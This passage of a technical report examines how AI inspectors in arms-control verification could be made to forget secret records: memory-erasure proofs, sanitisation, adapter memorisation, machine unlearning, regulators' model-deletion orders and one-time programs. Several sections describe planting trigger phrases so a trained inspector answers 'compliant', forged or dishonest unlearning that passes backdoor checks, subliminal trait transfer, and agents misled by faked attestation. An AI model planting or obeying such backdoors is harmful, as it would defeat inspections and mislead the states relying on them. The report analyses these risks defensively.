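The margin is still narrow. At the measured speed, a cheat would need 1.6 milliseconds to rebuild a label, so a chip that hashed 1.6 times as fast could beat the one-millisecond limit. Amodo uses a different function for the main processor and the accelerators, each suited to its hardware, so that neither can easily be used to cheat for the other. A state could build a special circuit that is faster than both, but raising γ to 2²⁰ would defeat a circuit 25 times as fast as the processor Amodo measured. By the same scaling rule, the wipe would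 then take about (20/16)², or 1.56, times as long, which is 67 minutes instead of 43.

The function used on the main processor also needs checking. It is built from the AES cipher and designed to look random to anyone who does not know its key, but the device must know the key to compute the labels. The security proof assumes an ideal hash function. samdorey considers the substitute good enough for this purpose, but rival states would want cryptographers to study it.

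Disks are much slower. Amodo's 1 TB test drive initially reached its advertised writing speed of 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GiB, it slowed to 70–180 MiB per second because only a small part of such a drive works as a fast cache. Filling the drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take about 24 hours, unless several drives can be filled in parallel, which Amodo plans to test.

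The tester also has to wipe every connected device at the same time. If the tester wiped the disks first and the memory second, a cheat could hide data in the memory while the disks were wiped, then copy it back to the disks before the memory was wiped.

### When the host becomes the tester

Amodo designed these wipes so that an inspecting party could check the inspected party's cluster. After an AI inspection, the inspected party instead has to check a machine that its rival supplied. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) explains that when a device changes hands, a wipe can protect the previous owner's data and give the new owner proof that no malicious software remains. After an inspection, a single wipe could remove both the host's training logs and the inspector's weights and test questions.

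The reversal means that the parties can tolerate less leftover memory when wiping an inspector than when wiping a cluster. The eraser cannot overwrite itself or the drivers it needs, and samdorey expects a minimal version of Linux to keep the unwiped part below 1 GiB. In a cluster this is almost harmless, because the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is 130 times the size of that space. But the same space could hold more than 3,800 copies of the 280 kB of tokens that the inspector read.

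A random question is also unlikely to hit something so small. The host would need roughly 3.5 million questions to cut a cheat's chance of hiding 280 kB in 130 GiB to one in a thousand. At one millisecond each, they could take nearly an hour. The questions would fall in nearly all of the 66,560 chunks, so the host would have to compute almost the entire filling itself to check the answers. It could do this in advance, since it chooses the seed.

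The mathematical guarantee has a gap that matters more for small secrets. Bursuc and colleagues prove their tightest bound for a cheat that never guesses and hashes only genuine labels. For a cheat that may do anything, their proof in effect shortens each label by log₂ *m* + log₂ *q* bits, where *m* is the number of labels stored. With Amodo's numbers, that is 32 + 15 = 47 bits out of 256, so the proof does not rule out a device that holds back 18 per cent of its memory, or 24 GiB out of 130. This can trouble a host even if nobody knows how to build such a device, and they leave closing the gap to later work.

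For a single inspection machine, Perito and Tsudik's original method looks better than the graphs. Amodo decided against sending random data from outside because a whole rack has about 500 TB to fill. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second that takes

500 × 10¹² × 8 / (400 × 10⁹) = 10,000 seconds,

or 2.8 hours. At the same speed, 130 GiB takes under three seconds, and reading it all back takes about as long again. A real transfer would be slower, but even at a hundredth of that speed the two together would take less than ten minutes. The host could generate the data with a cipher and a secret key, then generate it again to check the reply, so it would not need to store a copy. It would check every byte instead of a sample, and it would not have to guess how fast its rival's chips can hash.

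This works only if the machine cannot use another computer during the test. The host is well placed to ensure this, because it has the machine in its building and can disconnect every cable except the one for the test. A time limit would be a poor substitute. Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, so a computer up to 100 kilometres away could in principle reply within that time, and a server in the next rack could do so easily. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a tester distinguished one server's memory from another's by timing answers over a network.

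Disconnecting the cables does nothing about undeclared memory. A machine with extra storage hidden inside its chips would still return every random byte correctly.

### Data that survives overwriting

Proofs of erasure grew out of efforts to remove malicious software, which is harmless once it can no longer run. Secrets need stronger erasure, because a laboratory may be able to read them from a chip that no longer returns them in normal use. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both say that their protocols do not aim to defeat forensic recovery.

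The US standards agency, NIST, covers that problem in its guideline for organisations that dispose of storage media. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST's announcement defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Cyber Compliance Watch lists three grades of sanitisation. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach. "Purge" uses stronger techniques, such as erasing whole blocks of flash or destroying an encryption key, to prevent data recovery in a laboratory. "Destroy" means shredding, burning or otherwise ruining the medium.

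A proof of secure erasure gives strong evidence of a clear but does not amount to a purge. The effort also has to match the opponent, and a state with its own chip laboratories is about the most capable opponent there is. An organisation following the guideline mostly needs to satisfy itself and its auditors, whereas the host has to be sure about equipment its rival designed.

Flash drives show the difference between the grades. Many drives sold as 1 TB contain 1,024 GiB of flash, or about 1.1 × 10¹² bytes, of which the user can address only 10¹². The other 100 GB or so is spare cells, where old data can survive an overwrite. A tester could fill all the addressable space and read it back perfectly while the spare cells held two copies of the 43 GB key-value cache.

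Many drives have a built-in command that erases the spare cells too. The drive then reports that it has finished, which is the one-bit answer that Hao and colleagues describe. The host would have to trust the drive's maker and whoever last updated its software.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces a similar function in NVIDIA's accelerators, which clear memory when they run in confidential mode. A separate security processor on the chip overwrites the memory, and the driver signs its commands so that software outside the protected area cannot tamper with them. This gives some protection to the accelerator's memory, which is unencrypted and so is not erased when an enclave's key is lost. But the evidence that the memory was cleared still comes from NVIDIA's own hardware and software.

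Volatile memory is easier to erase, provided the power stays off long enough. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe against RAM attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker can restart a computer, or switch it off and quickly on again, and load a small program that copies whatever remains in memory. A restart may not cut power to the memory chips. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe* (2025) uses such a program to test whether a Linux setting that clears memory as programs release it could replace a separate wiping tool.

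Two rivals could use this attack as a check. Before the inspection, they would put distinctive marker text among the records. After the wipe, they would restart the machine and search its memory for the markers. Finding any would prove that the wipe had failed, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it had worked, since a malicious machine could detect the test.

Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, examined how use can physically alter a chip in ways that reveal the data it held. Fast-moving electrons can change the electrical behaviour of a transistor, and currents can slowly shift the metal in the wiring. An altered cell still returns the random data correctly when the tester requests it. These effects build up over time, so an encryption key that stays in one place for months is at greater risk than a cache that lasts an hour. Exploiting them would take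 a laboratory, which is one more reason for the host not to let a used machine leave the site.

Firmware chips and network switches have memory that Amodo's eraser does not reach. samdorey lists switches among the problems still to solve, though an inspection room could avoid them by connecting its machines directly. Firmware chips are harder to avoid, but the host could read each one with separate equipment before and after the inspection and compare the results, or the parties could use chips that software cannot rewrite. On some of Perito and Tsudik's sensors, part of the flash memory could already be locked against software rewrites, and only someone who physically attached a debugging tool could unlock it.

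### Leaving out the disks or shredding the machine

The Raspberry Pi loaded its software over a network, so it needed no storage card to start. A diskless inspection machine modeled on TRIS could do the same. The parties would avoid the 24-hour wipe and the spare flash cells, and cutting the power for about ten minutes would erase everything the inspector wrote, including the last gigabyte that the eraser cannot overwrite.

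Although a power cut is much simpler than a proof of erasure, the host needs both because each covers a weakness of the other. A hidden battery could preserve a memory module's contents through a power cut, as the lithium battery in the TRIS warhead barrier's pulse analyser would have done before Sandia removed it. Overwriting works on that module whether or not it has a battery, and the power cut clears the eraser's own working memory. Neither method reaches storage that is completely hidden in the machine.

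Shredding does reach it, because nobody has to know where the storage is:

| Method | What it erases | What it can miss | What the host has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill and read back | Nearly all the memory that software can address | The eraser's own memory, spare flash cells, firmware, hidden storage | The declared capacity and the absence of an accomplice |
| Built-in erase command | The whole drive, including spare cells | Other chips | The maker of the drive |
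| No disks and a long power cut | Volatile memory | Firmware, hidden batteries and storage | The inspection of the hardware |
| Shredding and burning | Everything in the machine | Copies that had already left | That this is the machine the inspector used |

Even shredding has to be thorough. A flash chip that stores one terabit on 100 square millimetres of silicon holds 1.25 GB per square millimetre, so a fragment two millimetres across could contain thousands of copies of the inspector's tokens. Reading a fragment would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, but burning or melting the pieces would cost little more and would spare the two sides an argument about whether they could be read.

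Machines are too expensive to shred after every inspection. Instead, the parties could use a diskless machine, overwrite its memory and cut its power after each batch of records, and shred its circuit boards when they retire it. Each wipe should take less than an hour. Until the boards are shredded, the host would have to guard the machine as if it still contained the secrets, because a hidden chip might have kept them.

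## When the inspector has learned from the secrets: deleting fine-tuned state

Overwriting and shredding work well on secrets stored outside the model's weights, such as in its cache and notes. But an inspector trained on the secret records also retains some information from them in its weights, and its owner may want those weights back.

Training an inspector on what it inspects can help it do its job. An AI company may keep its training logs in a private format and build its code on in-house libraries that no public model was trained on. An inspector that misreads the field for the number of examples per step will get the total computation wrong. It could keep a manual in its context, but the 70-billion-parameter inspector in the earlier example can read only 131,072 tokens at a time, and a company's code may contain many millions.

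Engineers would probably train an adapter, because it takes little compute. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), changes only the adapter's thin matrices and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The trained adapter is harder to check for secrets than any other memory in the machine. A tester can search a log file for a secret, but the adapter is millions of numbers, each of which may reflect many documents. Prompting the model may reveal a secret, but if it doesn't, the tester may have used the wrong prompt.

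### How much an adapter could hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training GPT-style models on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised it. The measure is

bits memorised = bits needed to store the data − bits needed with the model's help.

For example, 1,000 random tokens of 17 bits each take up 17,000 bits. If the trained model's predictions allow someone to compress them to 5,000 bits, the model has memorised the other 12,000. The researchers enlarged the dataset until the number of memorised bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 memorised bits per parameter, so a model can memorise far less than its file size suggests.

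An adapter with 40 million parameters, about twice as many as the one in the earlier example, could therefore hold

40 × 10⁶ × 3.6 / 8 = 18 × 10⁶ bytes,

or 18 MB, which is 64 times the 280 kB of tokens that the inspector read. This is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured whole models and not adapters. Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar test with random labels. Even at 0.8, the adapter could hold 4 MB, or 14 copies of the tokens. Cutting the adapter to a sixteenth of its size would not help much either, since at 3.6 bits per parameter it would still have room for four copies.

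A short training run would store far less than the maximum, but a small set of secret records is more likely to be memorised. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, and only then begin to replace memorised detail with general patterns. The tokens in the example would fill only about 1.5 per cent of the adapter's capacity, so the inspector could memorise much of the text during a long run on them alone.

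Training also creates other copies. The program that adjusts the weights typically keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, and most training software saves the whole state to disk at intervals in case of a crash. Any wipe has to cover these copies as well as the finished adapter.

### Destroying the weights or making the model unlearn

The simplest remedy is to destroy the adapter and everything else the training wrote. The base model never changed, so its owner loses only what the inspector learned during the inspection. The host then needs the same evidence of erasure as for any other data, such as an overwrite, a power cut or a shredded board.

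Machine unlearning is more ambitious, because the owner keeps the trained model and tries to remove the influence of particular records. An inspecting party might want this if its engineers had merged the adapter into the main weights, or if the inspector had learned to read a difficult format and the party hoped to keep that skill without the secrets. Most of the research responds to privacy laws that let people withdraw their data. Those people have the same problem as the host, because someone else holds the model and promises that their data's influence has been removed.

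*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without the unwanted records. Approximate unlearning saves money by editing the existing weights until they resemble those of a retrained model. The paper mainly argues that nobody can prove unlearning by looking at the weights, because different data can produce the same weights.

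The reason lies in how training works. At each step, the program takes a small batch of *b* records and moves the weights by the average of their gradients:

*wₜ₊₁* = *wₜ* − η × (*g₁* + … + *g_b*) / *b*,

where *gᵢ* is the change that record *i* alone would call for and η sets the size of the step. Only the average affects the weights. Suppose that, for one weight, a secret record has a gradient of 5 and a public record has a gradient of 1. Their average is 3. Two other public records with gradients of 4 and 2 also average 3, so they would move the weight by exactly the same amount.

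A dishonest owner can forge a training history. For each training step that used a secret record, the owner tries many random batches of permitted data and logs the one whose update is closest to the original. Thudi and colleagues showed that this works on standard models and datasets, within the small rounding error that checkers normally allow. The owner can then present a plausible record of training without the secret while leaving the model unchanged.

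Weights can contain the secret even if permitted data could have produced them. The forger picks each substitute batch by comparing it with the update that the secret caused, so the choice carries information about the secret. Picking the best of a million batches can carry about 20 bits at each step, and a run has thousands of steps.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim an owner can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. This suits an inspection better than a web company, because the training would happen in a sealed room under a program that both sides had approved. The need for an audit also favours a simple procedure. The paper describes a method called SISA, which divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. If an inspector had a separate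 adapter for every host, forgetting one host would require no retraining.

### Checks that a dishonest owner can pass

Later researchers tried to verify unlearning in two main ways. In a reproducing check, a verifier replays the model owner's record of retraining. In a backdoor check, the data owner plants records that teach the model an odd response to a trigger, then tests whether the response is gone after unlearning.

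*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes an attack that defeats both checks. The dishonest owner does retrain the model, so the record replays with an error of exactly zero, and the model almost always passes the backdoor check even though the retraining has not truly removed the target data. A second attack, based on forging, hardly ever passed the backdoor check. The backdoor check can therefore catch an owner who leaves the model unchanged, but not one who is willing to retrain it dishonestly.

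*Really Unlearned?* (2024) shows that a provider can also get past existing checks by fine-tuning the model. It proposes a check that uses pairs of records instead. The user asks the provider to delete one record, the trigger, but tests the model on the other, the reaction. The model's result on the reaction depends on whether the trigger was in the training data. The provider doesn't know which record the user will test, so it is harder to patch the answer. A host could plant such pairs in its logs, though they would test only whether the planted records had been erased.

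Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards designing unlearning so that it can be audited. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that comparison with a retrained model is generally not auditable, and replaces it with a statistical test on the model's outputs. In *TrustErase* (2026), a central authority trains the model, distributes secret components to the companies that run it, and later compares a company's edited version with the authority's own reference. Two rival states have no such authority, and if they had one, it could carry out the inspection itself.

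*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods at three scales on two benchmarks against four standards: the model seems to have forgotten the target data, it still works well on the rest, an attacker can't tell which records were in the training set, and an auditor can see that deletion happened. No method met all four. The last two conflict because a visible sign of deletion also reveals that the model once had the data. The paper's solution is to train a clear sign into the model that is hidden from ordinary users but that auditors with internal access can find.

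That could work for a company and its customers. It would work poorly for a treaty, because the audit compares the unlearned model with the original, and someone must therefore keep the weights that the host wants destroyed. The inspecting party would also have access to its model's internals after taking it home.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes that replays and cryptographic proofs fit most naturally when developers plan for verification from the start. The parties to an inspection can do that, but they can also arrange in advance to delete the trained part, which requires no theory of unlearning.

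### Models that regulators ordered companies to destroy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has avoided the problem in the same way. When companies built models on data they should not have had, the FTC required them to delete the models.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy those photos and 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed even partly from users' biometric data. In a letter to the World Privacy Forum, the FTC (2021) said it had made the order final without changes and promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report with trade secrets removed.

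WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in March 2022 over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022) quotes the same 90-day clause for models and reports a $1.5 million penalty. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) followed against Ring, which makes home security cameras and had used customers' videos for research.

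| Company | Models it had to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Any developed wholly or partly from users' biometric data | 90 days | Written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Any developed wholly or partly from children's data collected through Kurbo | 90 days | The same |
| Ring, 2023 | Any that Ring could reasonably identify as coming from annotated recordings made before March 2018 | 90 days, unless technically infeasible | The same, or a sworn explanation of why deletion was infeasible |

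None of the deletion clauses requires a company to list the models by hash, let an engineer search its disks or show how it destroyed anything. The Everalbum order does let the FTC demand further sworn reports, inspect records and interview staff, so a false statement might be discovered. Everalbum could also keep material that a court or another law required it to preserve, but it had to describe what it kept and later swear that it had destroyed it. The same conflict between deletion and preservation arose over OpenAI's chat logs.

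Ring's order covers only the models that Ring could reasonably identify, presumably because a company may not know which of its models descend from which data. An inspection could avoid that gap if the approved program recorded every training run from the beginning. The deadline would also have to be much shorter, because the adapter can be copied so quickly. At two bytes per parameter, its 40 million parameters take up 80 MB, which an ordinary one-gigabit link can transfer in less than a second.

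The most recent case suggests the remedy may be losing favour. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to another company. The FTC's announcement lists limits on what OkCupid may claim about privacy but no duty to delete models. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

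The recipient, the facial-recognition company Clarifai, deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It did not answer when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so the models could have influenced other products for more than a decade.

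No regulator could punish a state that swore falsely, so the parties to a treaty need safeguards that work without one.

### Hashes, temporary adapters, fresh copies and a ban

The parties could freeze the weights and hash them before and after the inspection. Hashing 140 GB at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so matching hashes show that the copy the tester examined is unchanged. They give no information about other copies, the cache or the notes.

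Hashing the main weights also misses adapters, because the hash would be the same even if a trained adapter were stored next to them. Two 80 GB accelerators that hold 140 GB of weights have 20 GB left, enough for 250 adapters of 80 MB. The tester would need a proof of secure erasure for that space.

It also matters who computes the hash, because a malicious machine could hash an untouched copy of the weights while running an altered one. A fresh random number, as in TRIS, would not prevent this. The host could read the weights with its own equipment, but only if the inspecting party is willing to reveal them. Revealing them is easy for an open model like those in Rinberg's prototype and difficult for a secret one. A mismatch does not prove that the inspector learned something, because a memory fault can also flip a bit. The sensible response is to destroy that copy and load another.

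If tuning is unavoidable, the adapter can be kept entirely in volatile memory on a machine without disks. Cutting the power for long enough then erases both the adapter and the running averages from training. The training software must not save its progress, so a crash would mean restarting training from the beginning.

Loading a fresh copy of the inspector for each inspection shows that the inspector starts without anything from earlier visits, if someone checks the copy's hash as it loads. This prevents an inspector from gathering secrets over many inspections and releasing them through later verdicts. But the old copy must still be deleted separately.

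The parties could enforce a ban on tuning by approving a program that contains no training code and measuring it when the machine starts. Limiting the machine's memory would be a weaker check. A machine with 160 GB could not train all 70 billion parameters in the ordinary way, which takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or more than a terabyte. But training an adapter needs only a small fraction of that beyond the model itself, so it might still fit.

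| Safeguard | What a successful check shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with matching hashes | The examined copy has not changed | Other copies, adapters, notes and caches |
| Adapter in volatile memory only | After a power cut, the declared memory no longer holds it | Hidden storage and copies made earlier |
| Fresh copy for each inspection | The new inspector carries nothing over in its weights | The fate of the old copy |
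| Ban on tuning, built into the approved program | The program that loaded cannot train the model | Changes after loading, and secrets in the context |

Banning the inspector from training on the host's records looks like the best starting point, because those records are dangerous to train on as well as secret. A host that knew the inspector would learn from its logs could plant examples that teach the inspector to answer "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appears.

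The inspector could learn the host's private format beforehand from mock records, much as the researcher in the GPT-2 pilot wrote the evaluation code against mock data. The host would supply invented logs in the real format. The inspecting party would train the inspector on them at its own site, where it could also search the logs for planted triggers and test the trained inspector. The trained weights would then contain no secrets to delete except the format itself. But the inspector would do worse on anything the mock records didn't cover, and a host with something to hide might leave out the relevant parts.

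### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Destroying a trained inspector may not be enough if its outputs survive and somebody trains another model on them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even beginning answers with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also with smaller open ones.

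The first model in this setup had the trait in its prompt, so an inspector with frozen weights might still have a similar effect after reading secret records. Filtering would not help much either, because a censor reading the lists of numbers would find nothing to remove. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links this transfer to adapter training, so the effect may depend on how the second model learns. The experiments also transferred a general disposition, which is much less specific than a parameter count or a line of code.

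A single yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, whatever the mechanism, and the leakage budget already counts it. Trait transfer matters when the outputs are long or numerous enough to train on. A set of 10,000 outputs of 30 tokens each could carry up to 5.1 million bits, whereas a year of weekly verdicts carries at most 52. The main concern is therefore written explanations, summaries of appeals and full answers like those AVERI received, especially if the inspecting party trains its next inspector on them.

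In a room like Cankaya's, with 10,000 inspections a day, separate verdicts could convey the same 5.1 million bits in about 17 months. An honest inspector that nearly always answered "compliant" would convey far less. A single daily verdict for the whole batch would prevent separate verdicts from adding up this way.

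## What a credible promise to forget is worth, and what deletion can be proved

Joint guards, sealed rooms and shredders are expensive, and they are worth the money only if the inspected party shows more to an inspector it expects to forget. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes a commercial version of this problem, a paradox in selling information. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth before seeing it, but after seeing it, the buyer has it without paying.

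Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, ask what would happen if a player in such a game could take a pill that erases chosen memories. The pill works once, it only removes knowledge, and what the player forgets cannot come back. The promise to forget is credible because the player remembers taking the pill and the other players see it being taken.

In one example, an American agent in the Soviet Union wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB won't pay before checking the list, and has no reason to pay afterward. A pill that erases the memory of the list makes the sale possible. The KGB first pays a go-between and holds the agent while it checks the list. It then either keeps the list and gives up the money, or takes the pill and gets a refund.

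Schlegel and Sun also give a simpler version with four equally likely cases, in which only the seller knows which is true. The buyer must choose between actions A and B. A is right in case 1, and B is right in case 2. Suppose the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns nothing, while either action earns 5 in cases 3 and 4. The seller asks for 4.

| What the buyer does | Buyer's result in cases 1 and 2 | Buyer's result in cases 3 and 4 |
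|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 5 on average | 5 |
| Pays without looking | 6 | 1 |
| Looks and keeps the information for nothing | 10 | 5 |
| Looks, then either pays or forgets | 6, by paying | 5, by forgetting |

The buyer averages 3.5 by paying without looking and 5 by guessing, so the buyer would rather guess. The seller won't let the buyer look for free, so without the pill there is no sale. With the pill, the buyer averages 5.5 and the seller averages 2.

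Forgetting still leaves the buyer with some information. A buyer who remembers taking the pill can work out that case 3 or case 4 is true, which is one bit, as much information as a yes-or-no verdict. But the buyer no longer knows which case it is, and the seller can still sell that information to someone else.

The player who forgets can also profit directly. Schlegel and Sun borrow an example from the computer engineer Wei Dai, in which a shop meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at between 0 and 1. A shop that remembers a purchase doubles its price from 0.30 to 0.60 the next day, so some customers hold back on the first day, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shop that forgets charges 0.50 on both days and earns an average of 0.50. An inspecting party could gain in the same way, because its opponent would have less reason to hold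 back.

### Bargaining inside an enclave

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) simulated a market in which language models bought passages from 725 research papers. The buyers read each passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the marketplace erased whatever they rejected, so nobody had to prove that the buyers had forgotten it. Buyers that could inspect the passages produced better answers.

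*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves to make AI agents forget. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into the enclave, and the investor's agent has a spending limit. The inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. If either rejects the deal, the enclave deletes the session.

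Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Outside the enclave, the investor could take the idea without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40. Inside, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the investor pays the inventor 70 and gains 30.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer this to a cryptographic proof of selected facts because a buyer may not know which facts to ask about. A seller could prove that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and a buyer who expected a forklift could receive an elephant. An AI inspector that reads everything could notice a violation that nobody had thought to ask about.

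The model also allows for enclaves that fail. Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among five enclave providers so that any three can rebuild it. Three providers have no reason to collude if

(1 − *d*) × *V* / 3 ≤ *d* × *C*,

where *V* is the value of the secret, *d* is the chance that someone detects the theft and *C* is what each provider then loses. With *d* at 4.4 per cent and *C* at $7.5 billion, the arrangement protects secrets worth up to about $1.03 billion. A more valuable invention calls for partial disclosure, in which the inventor reveals only as much as the enclaves can protect.

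Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. They derive *d* from a 0.5 per cent chance of detecting a breach at any one provider. If that chance were 0.05 per cent, the limit would fall to about $100 million. An attack like DDRop, which leaves no sign visible to its victim, could make detection very unlikely. A provider that stole secrets on its government's orders might also lose far less than $7.5 billion, so rival states can take little reassurance from the calculation.

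The agents cannot check whether they are in an enclave. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it described one. A passing attestation check raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the ten models revealed less after it. A failed check cut the average to 0.09.

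No enclave existed in any of these runs, and the attestation results were fake. A model learns about its surroundings only from the text it receives, so anyone who controls that text can fake evidence that the environment is sealed. An inspected party should therefore have its own engineers check the environment and should not let an AI agent decide what to reveal.

### What the inspected party would show

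Arms control has its own form of Arrow's paradox. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal that needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it learned. A deal that requires inspections is possible only if

*m*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *m*ₘₐₓ,

where *m*ₘᵢₙ is the least monitoring that deters cheating and *m*ₘₐₓ is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, their model predicts that the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. An inspector that reliably forgot would raise *m*ₘₐₓ.

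Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows what can happen without such an inspector. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

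In the running example of a limit on training runs, the inspected party might decide as follows:

| Material | To an inspector that remembers | To an inspector that forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Declared total of computation | Show | Show |
| Records of chip use and power | Show in summary | Show in full |
| Parameter count and amount of training data | Withhold | Show |
| Training logs and code | Withhold | Show |
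| Military work on the same chips | Withhold | Show only enough to account for the chips |

The inspected party would hold something back even from an inspector that forgets, because forgetting might fail. Suppose a leak of its logs and code would cost it *L*, a year of the agreement is worth *G* to it, and *q* is the chance of a leak during that year. Opening the records makes sense if

*q* × *L* < *G*.

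If a leak would do 20 times as much harm as the agreement is worth, *q* must stay below 5 per cent. A one-in-a-thousand risk at each weekly inspection adds up to 5.1 per cent over a year, slightly above that limit. *L* is also hard to estimate because, as Daley points out, a rival may later use better AI systems to learn more from data it has stored.

Credible forgetting would also make a refusal more informative. Suppose one state in ten cheats, and cheats always refuse to open their logs. If 80 per cent of honest states also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating only from 10 to 12 per cent. If credible forgetting reduces that share to 5 per cent, a refusal raises the probability to 69 per cent. Cheats would then be under pressure to open their logs or forge them.

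Schlegel and Sun also apply the pill to war. Two generals inspect each other's bases, negotiate a settlement that reflects their relative strength, and forget the details. But a general who remembers agreeing to give up most of the disputed land can still infer that the other army was stronger. An AI inspection can reveal less, because the inspector need only report whether the inspected party kept to the limit.

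### Why no test can rule out a copy

All of these benefits assume that the pill works. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that software agents could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevented it. Unlike a person, a computer can copy its files in seconds before the pill erases them.

If two machines read the same secret and then overwrite all their memory, but one first sends a copy to another computer, both still end up in exactly the same state, because copying ordinary data does not change the original. They then produce the same results on every test, so no examination of a machine can show the inspected party whether it sent a copy.

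Bartusek and Khurana (2022) likewise conclude in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* that cryptography cannot enforce privacy laws against a company that secretly keeps people's data. Encrypting the data does not solve the problem, because the company can keep the encrypted copy too.

Evidence of erasure is therefore only as good as the evidence that nothing escaped beforehand. If *c* is the chance that a copy got out, *r* is the chance that data remained in the machine, and the two are independent, the total risk is

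1 − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*).

With *c* at 2 per cent and *r* at 1 per cent, the risk is about 3 per cent, and even a perfect wipe would only reduce it to 2 per cent. The parties can repeat a wipe if someone doubts it, but they have to collect the evidence about escape during the inspection, because they can't do so afterwards. This means watching the cables, the power supply and the people who enter the room.

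### Programs that run only once

A one-time program would let its holder run it on a single input and learn nothing except the output. If the inspecting party handed over its inspector in this form, the host could not practise against it.

Ordinary software cannot be limited to one run, because the host could save a copy before the first run and run that instead. A one-time program requires a component called a one-time memory, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008. *Towards Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou, 2018) describes how it works. The memory holds two strings, lets the reader choose one and makes the other permanently unavailable. To build a one-time program, the designer scrambles the program and supplies one such memory for each bit of the input, containing one key for a 0 and another for a 1. The holder can read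 only one key from each memory, and the chosen keys unlock exactly one run.

Schlegel and Sun suggest that quantum mechanics could in theory provide such programs. But according to *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025), they are impossible without some assumption about the hardware, even with idealised quantum computers. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) notes that one common choice, a tamper-proof token, is hard to build and has had security flaws. It adds that such tokens can be thought of as enclaves, so two rival states would again have to trust a chip.

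Size is another obstacle. The 131,072 tokens in the running example are 2.2 million bits, and each bit would need its own one-time memory. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations to read those tokens. Even at an optimistic 32 bytes per operation, the scrambled program would be nearly 600 petabytes.

### Deletion certificates from quantum physics

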